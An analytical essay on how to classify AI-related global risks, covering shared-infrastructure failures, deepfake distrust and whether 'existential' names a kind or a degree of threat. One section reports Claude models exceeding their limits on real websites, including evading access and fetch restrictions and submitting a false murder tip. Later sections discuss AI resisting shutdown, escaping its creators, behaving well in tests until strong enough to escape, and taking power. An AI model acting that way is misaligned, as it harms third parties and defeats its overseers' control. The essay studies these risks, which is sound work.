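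Most real systems share some components and not others. Reliability engineers often describe this with a "beta factor", β, the fraction of each system's failure risk that comes from shared causes. If p is each operator's chance of failure, then approximately:

chance that all ten fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)¹⁰

If only a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times lower than with complete sharing, but still 10¹⁷ times higher than with no sharing. Almost all of the danger comes from the shared part, so an operator who wants to prevent a total failure should look for shared components first.

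There is still a good argument for sharing software, because a large supplier can afford better engineers than a small water company can. If the supplier's software cut each operator's annual chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, expected failures across the ten networks would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 a year. Sharing would then do less damage on average unless losing all ten networks at once was more than 100 times as bad as losing one. The shared system is probably the better choice for office email, but it may not be for electricity, which the other networks need in order to restart.

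### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and Teams meeting service failed in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours. AI did not cause the outage, which Microsoft described as "not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. But it is a useful analogy, because a single fault cut off email and Teams at thousands of otherwise unconnected organisations, including Britain's National Health Service.

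*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's preliminary account. In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that direct traffic to its services. The update contained a defect that could use up a server's processing power and memory under heavy load. Microsoft had load-tested the update mainly on weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

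Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three ordinary conditions that eventually exposed the defect: planned maintenance that had reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic onto the email gateways, and the busiest hours of the North American day. The company says its servers would normally have coped with all three at once. This time some servers stopped responding, and the system sent their traffic to servers that were still working, which had the same defect and failed in turn. At the lowest point, reached within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive.

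The spare servers did not help because they were copies of the servers that had failed. Sending work to a spare machine protects against a broken disk or a power cut in one building, but it can spread a software fault. Repairs were slow because the fault was months old, so Microsoft could not fix it by undoing its latest change, and because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted.

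An AI model that many operators share could fail in much the same way. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions could go undetected through testing and months of use, then affect every copy on the same day. It might also be harder to notice than an email server outage, because a model that has begun to give bad advice about pump pressures still appears to be working.

### Loss of manual skills

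A network can survive the loss of its software if people can run it by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three electricity companies. The companies still had crews who knew how to close the circuit breakers manually, so they sent them to the substations and restored supply within hours.

Automation tends to wear away this protection. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine does the routine work, its operator gets less practice, and less still as the machine improves, yet the operator has to take over in exactly the situations that are too difficult for the machine.

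There is some evidence that AI has this effect in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before and some after the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. If the fall is mostly a loss of skill, experienced doctors lost that skill within a few months.

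Operators can slow the loss with regular drills with the software switched off. But drills cost money and interrupt service, and a manager may find them hard to justify after five years without a failure.

### Software flaws found faster than they are fixed

Shared software is more dangerous when people discover its flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Security researchers list newly disclosed flaws in a public catalogue, each with a CVE number. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

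The count exaggerates the change somewhat. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, points out that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the catalogue would have grown even if nobody had found more flaws. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of flaws, a share that has stayed steady. But because the total has doubled, that share now amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 670.

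Google's security researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, but their total has also risen. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month.

Figures for repairs are harder to interpret. The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. (Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it.) EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

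| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that the public ledger listed as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Flaws that the ledger listed as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported nearly 12,000 new findings since September but recorded only 15 new fixes. The ledger undercounts repairs because it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher figure of 629 confirmed repairs in open-source projects, but that is still only about one for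 every eight of the 5,087 flaws.

The 18,000 fixes in that headline were to Anthropic's own systems. A rich company can fix its own code quickly, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library has to read each report, decide whether it is right, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner but still had to spend time on them.

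Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, identify the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the new version. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before Anthropic publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Shorter deadlines give attackers less time to find the same flaw independently, but also leave less time to test the repair.

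An untested repair can itself bring a network down, and some people believe this is already happening. In one week of November 2026, serious failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped all US flights for four hours. Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations that were rushing to install repairs. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) also links the outages to the rush, and reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July.

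The published causes give this theory limited support. Of the nine incidents Hochstein lists, only the NSA's is explicitly linked to repairing a security flaw. The aviation failure seems to have begun with a new router, and the payroll company Workday had trouble with its backup site. In *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026), Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns the outage tracker Downdetector, said the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Large outages have become rarer since about 2022 in Downdetector's data, although the service cannot identify their causes.

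The surge in newly discovered flaws may also be temporary. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that it had peaked for that operating system. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one, so the shared software could be safer after a few bad years than it was before. That depends on whether people write new code, much of it with AI, more carefully than they wrote the old code.

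### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

AI systems can also cause problems on other people's networks when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

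The form was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the model not to log in, buy things, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained none.

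The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator acted on it. Anthropic says all the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The company has an interest in saying so, but it also chose to publish the cases, notified the agencies and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

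These incidents are far too small to count as global risks, but they show how a larger accident could begin, with an ordinary task and a gap in the instructions. Every copy of a model that receives those instructions is subject to the same gap. The tip was dated 18 July, and the police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. A model that controlled equipment could do much more damage in that time than one that filled in forms.

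### Why infrastructure fragility might be an economic risk

The best reason to move infrastructure fragility to the economic group is that firms create much of it by saving money. A bank that chooses the most popular model gets a lower price and a product that many others have tested. If the model later fails everywhere, the bank bears only its own losses, not the extra damage that comes from everyone failing together. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and pollution is the standard example. Each bank can therefore choose sensibly while the whole system becomes too dependent on one supplier.

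Giles describes a similar pattern in banking over the past few years. A company introduces something new and spends less on resilience, outages gradually increase, customers complain, and the company raises that spending again. Engineers can fix each fault, but they do not set the budget. For lasting improvement, a government could make suppliers pay for the damage their failures cause, or require important operators to keep a second supplier. Both are economic policies, and the World Economic Forum also classifies infrastructure disruptions as economic risks.

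Even if the scheme sorts risks by what they harm, water and power failures fit better in the technological group than the economic one, because their worst harm is not economic. When a water system fails, people care more about having no clean water than about the lost revenue. A day without office email could reasonably go in the economic group.

### Being deceived and ceasing to believe

Deepfakes can damage people's beliefs in two opposite ways. A viewer may believe a fake clip of a politician taking a bribe, or may reject a genuine one after hearing that such fakes are common. Better detection tools and warnings mostly address belief in fakes, and a badly designed warning can make people more likely to reject genuine clips.

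Distrust of recordings helps people who have something to hide. The US law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2018. A person caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake, and the claim is more plausible if the audience knows that convincing fakes exist. The liar does not need to be able to make one.

In September 2025, for example, a video spread online of someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. The White House press office had indicated that the video was genuine and showed a contractor at work, but President Trump told reporters that it was probably AI-generated. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

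### What the experiments found

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, tested for both deception and uncertainty. They showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two versions were short extracts with no explanation, and the third was the full video, in which the actor who supplied the voice appears and reveals the trick. They then asked participants whether Obama had ever used the insult.

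Only about 16 percent of participants said that he had, and the share was similar for all three versions. About a third were unsure, so the deepfake left more people uncertain than deceived. About 36 percent were unsure after watching the unexplained extracts, compared with about 28 percent after the full video. People who were unsure also tended to trust news on social media less. The study used one famous clip with an improbable insult, so a more believable fake might deceive more people.

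Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented 5,750 Americans with made-up scandals about a politician, as video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake video believed it, but audio and text were about as convincing. This suggests that deepfakes add little to what a liar could already achieve with a written story. When the researchers mixed real and fake clips, party loyalty affected participants' judgment of the real clips more than of the fake ones.

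In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran the main test of whether false claims of fakery work. Across five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals in which politicians had made offensive remarks. Some then saw a response from the politician calling the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician urged supporters to rally against opponents.

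Both versions raised support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal, and they worked better than silence or an apology. They even worked on some voters from the opposing party. But the claims made little difference when participants watched a video of the remarks. They also did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

It is encouraging that the excuse failed against video, but this may not last. The researchers gathered their data between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a realistic clip with sound by typing a sentence. People probably trusted video then because it was hard to fake. If they come to trust it as little as text, the excuse may start to work for video too.

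Warnings about deepfakes could speed up that change. In two survey experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that such warnings made people more likely to reject genuine political videos but no better at recognising fake ones.

### How more fakes affect belief

Fakes affect even a careful viewer. Suppose such a viewer sees 10,000 clips and accepts 95 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the fakes.

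| | 1% of clips are fake | 30% of clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips the viewer accepts | 9,405 | 6,650 |
| Fake clips the viewer accepts | 20 | 600 |
| Chance that an accepted clip is real | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| Real clips the viewer rejects | 495 | 350 |

The viewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the share of accepted clips that are fake rises from one in 471 to about one in 12.

The viewer may respond by becoming more suspicious. Suppose they now accept only 60 percent of real clips and 5 percent of fakes. When 30 percent of clips are fake, the chance that an accepted clip is real rises to 96.6 percent. The viewer accepts 450 fewer fakes but rejects 2,800 real clips instead of 350, an increase of 2,450. These rejections create the liar's dividend, because a guilty politician benefits if the real, incriminating clip is among those rejected.

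Most people are less skilled than this viewer. A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues of 56 studies, with about 86,000 participants in total, found that people classified real and fake material correctly only about 56 percent of the time. A viewer who accepts 60 percent of real clips and half of the fakes has roughly that skill. If 30 percent of clips are fake, a clip this viewer accepts has a 74 percent chance of being real, compared with 70 percent for a clip chosen at random.

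Viewers consider who published a clip and whether other outlets confirm it, as well as its appearance, which is all the example takes into account. The publisher and outside confirmation are much better guides than appearance, so if fakes become common, people may return to publishers they already trust. This protects them much less if those publishers are careless.

### Recent campaigns

Political campaigns now use deepfakes openly. In October 2025, early in the campaigns for the 2026 US midterm elections, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee posted an AI-made video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. It showed him saying words he had spoken to a reporter but that had not been filmed. The next month Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying things he had never said.

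Neither sponsor hid its identity, so these videos were closer to aggressive advertising than to secret forgery. They may still contribute to distrust, because a party that publishes realistic footage of events that never happened gives voters a reason to doubt its genuine footage too. Governments can create the same distrust. In January 2026, the White House posted a photograph of an arrested protester that had been altered to make her appear to be crying.

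A more dangerous kind of fake appeared in Ireland days before the presidential election in October 2025. The video imitated a news bulletin from the national broadcaster and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She had not withdrawn, and she won with about 63 percent of the vote. The fake might have mattered more in a close race or on the morning of the vote.

### Effects smaller than many people feared

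Deepfakes appear to have disrupted the many national elections of 2024 less than commentators widely predicted. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 viral pieces of AI-made content across the UK, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

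One explanation is that false stories were never scarce. A forger could already crop a photograph or put a new caption on an old video, and most people who share such material already agree with its message. Making fakes easier to produce increases the supply of false stories but doesn't necessarily increase the demand for them.

The evidence on general trust is also weaker than it may look, because deepfakes cannot have caused most of the decline in trust in the media. Gallup found in 2025 that only 28 percent of Americans trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount, the lowest figure it had recorded. But the figure had been falling since the 1970s and was already down to 32 percent in 2016, a year before the word "deepfake" came into use.

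People who remain worried reply that these studies measure the wrong harm. A count of viral fakes misses those that circulate in private messages, and it cannot include a true recording that voters dismissed as fake. A change in a national result is also a very demanding test, since few single events cause one. And the tools of 2024 were worse than those of 2026. These are good reasons not to treat the 2024 results as a forecast, but they are not evidence that serious harm has occurred, and the claim that deepfakes have already damaged trust worldwide still lacks support.

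### When disbelief threatens a state

The strongest case for putting deepfake distrust under a different heading comes from Gabon. By late 2018, its president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months after a stroke. The government released a New Year video to show he was well. Bongo looked stiff and blinked little, and opponents suggested the video was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as evidence that something was wrong. Forensic analysts later found no sign of manipulation.

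The soldiers had other grievances, and the coup failed within hours. But doubts about an apparently genuine video still harmed the security of a state, and the scheme defines geopolitical risks by that kind of harm. Similar doubts could be more dangerous between nuclear powers. In a crisis, one government may publish a recording to prove that an attack was an accident, and the other may have minutes to decide whether to believe it.

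Governments can check a video's claims through direct telephone lines, satellites and spies, so they depend less on a single video than voters do. Preparation also helps, as Ukraine showed in March 2022. Its government had warned people to expect a fake surrender video, and when a crude deepfake of President Zelensky appeared, he quickly denied it in a genuine video. This worked because Ukrainians still believed the genuine video.

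## Is "existential" a kind of threat or a degree of severity?

If one nuclear power dismissed another's genuine recording as a deepfake and the resulting war ended civilization, the threat could be classed as social, because AI eroded trust, or geopolitical, because states went to war. Both labels name a part of the world that AI would harm. "Existential" also fits, but it describes how severe the harm would be.

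The main objection to the fifth group is that "existential" describes a threat's severity rather than its kind. Any threat in the other four groups could also belong in the fifth if the harm became severe enough, so the groups cannot be mutually exclusive. A hospital would have the same problem if it sorted patients into "heart", "lungs", "bones" and "dying". A patient dying of a heart attack would belong under both "heart" and "dying", however strictly the hospital defined "heart".

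A threat can even change groups while it is happening. If hackers use AI to black out a continent for a day, the attack is geopolitical, but it becomes existential if the blackout lasts so long that civilization collapses permanently. Planners have to classify the threat before anyone knows how severe it will be.

Some researchers treat geopolitical threats as possible causes of extinction. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that named both dangers. The article describes them as unlikely but potentially apocalyptic, separating likelihood from severity.

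### Bostrom's definition

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition comes from a grid that classifies risks by scope, which is how many people a risk affects, and intensity, which is how badly it affects each of them.

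| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk has the widest scope and the greatest intensity, and its definition doesn't include a cause. Bostrom's list of sudden ways humanity could end includes nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). It also includes "something unforeseen", which could have any cause.

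The threshold for an existential risk is very high. Extinction is the clearest example, but not the only one. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would count as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it. A permanent world dictatorship would be existential even if it killed fewer people.

Bostrom also divides existential risks into four groups, according to how humanity loses its future. In a "bang", a sudden disaster kills everyone. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilization achieves only a narrow part of what is desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization gradually loses what people value. An engineered virus and a rogue AI could both cause a bang, so these groups, too, describe outcomes.

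### The case for a separate group

People who want to keep the existential group usually have loss of control in mind, which does have its own mechanism. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The reasoning behind such examples is that a very capable system could have almost any goal, including a foolish one, and would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. It could therefore resist its operators without malice. There would be no attacker to arrest or broken part to replace, because the system would be working well towards the wrong goal. The trading programs that learned to collude did something similar on a tiny scale, but their designers could still change the software at any time.

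Another reason is that nobody can manage an existential risk by trial and error. Microsoft found the defect behind its November 2026 outage and published a report, but an existential catastrophe might leave nobody to do the same. Bostrom concludes that people have to anticipate such risks and pay for prevention before seeing an example.

People can still learn from smaller failures. Anthropic learned of a gap in its instructions from the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which did almost no harm. But lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. A system that is too weak to escape has a reason to behave well until it is stronger, so a good record in tests could be misleading.

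Existential risks are also easy to neglect, partly because people find it hard to take seriously a disaster that nobody has witnessed. If loss of control were placed in the technological group, it would be listed with outages that happen every month, and a committee that ranked entries by past losses would put it last. Governments also have a weak incentive to act alone. A country with 1 percent of the world's people would receive about 1 percent of the benefit of a measure that protected everyone, but might have to pay the whole cost.

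Only the argument from mechanism supports treating loss of control as a distinct kind of threat. The arguments about trial and error and about neglect apply equally to an all-out nuclear war, so they are reasons to mark the most severe outcomes, whatever their cause.

### Does AI add a new risk or change old ones?

Some analysts doubt that AI as a distinct existential threat should be the main concern. GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026) argues that AI probably won't end the world on its own, and that the bigger risk may be that it helps people start a catastrophe they cannot stop. This fits the Federation of American Scientists' emphasis on how AI changes existing risks.

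The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) explains how this could work with a formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might cause harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence is the resulting harm. AI can increase all three by giving attackers more skill, making networks harder to understand and leaving defenders less time to respond. If risk is the product of these factors, raising each by 20 percent would raise the risk by 73 percent (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). A government that accepted this account could keep its old list of risks and assess how AI changes each one.

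Those who think loss of control is new can reply that the formula handles it poorly. If there are no terrorists, the threat from terrorism is zero, and so is the risk, however weak the network is. But poor oversight of a powerful AI system could itself create the hostile actor. *Converging Risks* accepts that the boundary between threat and vulnerability may blur in this way. The companion briefing, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), adds that self-improving AI systems may become far more capable than people and may not be controllable.

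The two sides are closer than they first appear, because they disagree mostly about what AI will become. People who see AI as a "normal technology" expect humans and institutions to remain the main actors, which would make loss of control a kind of industrial accident. People who expect AI to become an "autonomous power" think that old remedies such as arms control will not be enough, since nobody has experience of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. Giving loss of control its own group therefore partly assumes the second forecast.

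### Decisive and accumulative risk

AI may be able to cause an existential catastrophe without superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two paths. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, a long series of smaller disruptions weakens society until an event it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

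| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many less powerful AI systems |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Through particular areas, such as markets or news |
| Course | Accelerates without a check | Builds up, with partial recoveries, until a trigger |
| Proposed oversight | Central control, as with nuclear weapons | Many sector regulators that share data |

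Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices are full of security holes. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. People no longer believe official information, which slows repairs, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

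Every part of this scenario already belongs to one of the first four groups. If such a path is possible, an "existential" office that watched only for superintelligence would miss it, and so would a finance ministry that watched only markets. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks leave gaps where risks can build up unnoticed.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to think a collapse could reach every country, but not that it would be permanent. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and Europe's population recovered within about 200 years. To be existential, a collapse would also have to prevent such a recovery,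 and the scenario does not explain how it would.

Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would combine. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason for better monitoring, in which regulators look for early signs that society is close to a critical threshold. But she doesn't specify where the thresholds are. Until someone can estimate them, regulators could collect a lot of data without knowing whether it was alarming.

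### AI as a risk factor

AI can also contribute to an existential catastrophe that has another cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not be an existential risk itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond. The usual example is war between great powers, which might leave humanity's future intact but would encourage countries to use or develop weapons that could destroy that future.

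Their paper describes how an AI race between states could have this effect. The rivals might cooperate less on all kinds of problems, take fewer safety precautions, invest in autonomous weapons, and become more likely to fight. None of this requires an AI system with human-level intelligence. The paper presents these links as a hypothesis and does not estimate their strength.

Risk factors are hard to classify. Suppose the chance of an existential nuclear war this century is 1 percent without an AI race and 1.5 percent with one. The race then accounts for a third of the total risk, even though no AI system has escaped human control. The five-group scheme would put the race in the geopolitical group, so a reader who looked only at the existential group would miss it.

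Some researchers rank this sort of indirect danger highest. Cremades (2026) describes a survey of emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risk, which he and colleagues published in *One Earth*. They ranked the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems first, weak state capacity second, and a declining ability to work out what is true sixth. The study's threshold is well below Bostrom's. It is roughly an event that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt a system such as food, energy or government.

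### Catastrophe from several crises at once

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks whether one could lead to an existential catastrophe even if the usual conditions for an AI takeover are absent at the start. The paper therefore makes three assumptions about the coming decades:

- No single person, company or state dominates the world.
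- Change is fast, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents are common, but none has a goal so insatiable that it tries to seize the whole world's resources.

The argument that AI's combined harms could be existential starts from a scenario in which AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the armed forces and research. It then depends on three claims: AI causes several distinct harms, the harms together are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

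To illustrate the second claim, suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 1,000. If the attack came at the height of the epidemic, the two together might kill 150,000, because hospitals would lose their records when the wards were fullest.

Bales focuses on harms that weaken society's ability to solve problems, because these can make other harms worse. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust the people and money needed for the next one. Rich people who can protect themselves may have little reason to help, and disinformation can prevent agreement about what is wrong.

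A weakened society could then lose control of its future in three ways. A small group might take power and keep it. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors had done so, until nobody could take control back. Or AI systems might seize power deliberately, which would be easier if people had already given them weapons and authority.

In a gradual handover, people lose control mainly because of economic competition, without any rebellion by AI. This makes even "loss of control" harder to separate from the other groups than the example of the mathematical superintelligence suggests.

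Bales calls all three endings speculative and deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as better defences against cyberattack. The paper gives reasons to study a polycrisis, but a government could not use it to decide how much to spend on preventing one.

### One accumulative path, step by step

The path from distrust to failed cooperation to war is a useful test, because researchers have studied parts of it.

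It begins when AI-made fakes cause lasting distrust. The Obama deepfake experiment showed that a fake can leave viewers unsure, but there is little evidence so far of lasting, widespread distrust.

Distrust then has to prevent cooperation, and the evidence for this step is better, at least within countries. In a 2022 study of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found fewer COVID-19 infections where people trusted their governments and each other more. They estimated that the world might have had about 40 percent fewer infections if trust between people in every country had been at least as high as in Denmark. The estimate assumes that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries cannot prove.

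Governments can sometimes cooperate without trust. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other in 1987, but agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles because each could send inspectors to check. Fakes would do less harm to such an agreement than to one that relied on published recordings.

Failed cooperation would then have to lead to war, and it usually does not. When the same missile treaty ended in 2019, the two countries did not fight. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when a government has to interpret a warning quickly. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that military AI shortens the time for such judgments. It describes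 the use of AI in nuclear command systems as the most serious long-term risk from military AI.

Finally, the war has to destroy humanity's future. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine. This would be the worst disaster in history, but billions of people might survive it. Whether it would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors could rebuild, which is unknown.

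Even if every step is plausible, the whole path may be unlikely. If each of the four steps had a 20 percent chance of following from the one before, the path would have a chance of one in 625 (0.2⁴). But there may be many such paths. If there were ten independent paths with the same odds, the chance of at least one occurring would be about one in 63. Finding a weak step in one scenario therefore does not rule out accumulative risk, though its defenders have yet to show how many paths there are.

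### Sorting catastrophes by how capable the AI is

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* covers only catastrophes that cause human extinction or the end of civilization, and sorts them by how capable the AI is. Holding severity constant in this way avoids mixing it with kind.

| Level of AI | What it can do | Example of a catastrophe |
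|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Performs particular tasks, sometimes better than people | Terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon |
| Young | Slightly exceeds human ability and has begun to improve itself | AI causes a disaster in order to escape its creators |
| Mature | Has taken over the world | AI carries out a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips |

They also sort by who or what is responsible, with separate columns for human error, terrorism, companies that take risks for profit, the AI itself, and a race between several parties. Readers can use the level of AI to estimate how long people have to prepare, and the column to judge whom to regulate. The combined grid drew attention to dangers they thought others had overlooked, including bioterrorists with narrow AI.

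The classification is out of date in one respect. It relied on a 2017 survey in which researchers gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061, and it assumed that AI would advance from one level to the next. But the Federation of American Scientists calls the abilities of current models "jagged" because the models do very well at some tasks and fail badly at others. A model that can break into a hardened network but makes elementary mistakes elsewhere is hard to classify as either narrow or young.

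The grid includes accidents in critical infrastructure, which the five-group scheme would normally class as technological, and races between several parties, which it would normally class as geopolitical. "Existential" works well here as a condition for entering the list, but sorting the entries required other questions.

### Three ways to repair the fifth group

One fix is to make severity a second axis, so that every threat gets one of the four remaining groups and a level such as "serious", "catastrophic" or "existential". A second is to rename the fifth group "loss of control" and move out any threats that don't fit that name. A third is to keep the existential group but explicitly allow overlap, so that a threat can have both an ordinary group and an existential label. Five cases show how these fixes differ.

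| Case | Severity as a second axis | "Loss of control" group | Deliberate overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to make a virus that kills nearly everyone | Geopolitical, existential level | Geopolitical | Geopolitical and existential |
| A government uses AI surveillance to rule forever | Social, existential level | Social | Social and existential |
| Automated trading causes a deep but temporary recession | Economic, serious level | Economic | Economic |
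| An AI agent sends the police a false tip | Technological, below "serious" | Loss of control | Technological |
| AI takes power from people permanently | No obvious group, existential level | Loss of control | Existential |

A second axis for severity answers the original objection. Each axis then covers one question, as in Bostrom's grid, and a planner can record that a cyberattack would probably be serious but might be existential. This adds work and some false precision, because someone has to judge the severity of every threat, often with very little evidence. They also have to estimate how likely that severity is, since almost any threat could be existential if one imagines a long enough chain of events.

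Treating "existential" only as a degree of severity leaves no group that clearly fits a permanent AI takeover. A takeover would harm states, economies and people's rights at once, so it doesn't belong solely in the geopolitical, economic or social group. The technological group covers systems that fail or become insecure, not ones that competently pursue the wrong goal. A designer could broaden that group's definition to include them, but loss of control would then be easy to overlook among risks such as outages.

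Renaming the group solves that problem. It gives engineers a specific mechanism to study and includes minor incidents that might provide early warnings. But an engineered pandemic and a permanent dictatorship would go back to the ordinary groups, with nothing to mark them as existential. The scheme would also still mix two principles, since "economic" refers to what AI harms and "loss of control" to how the harm happens.

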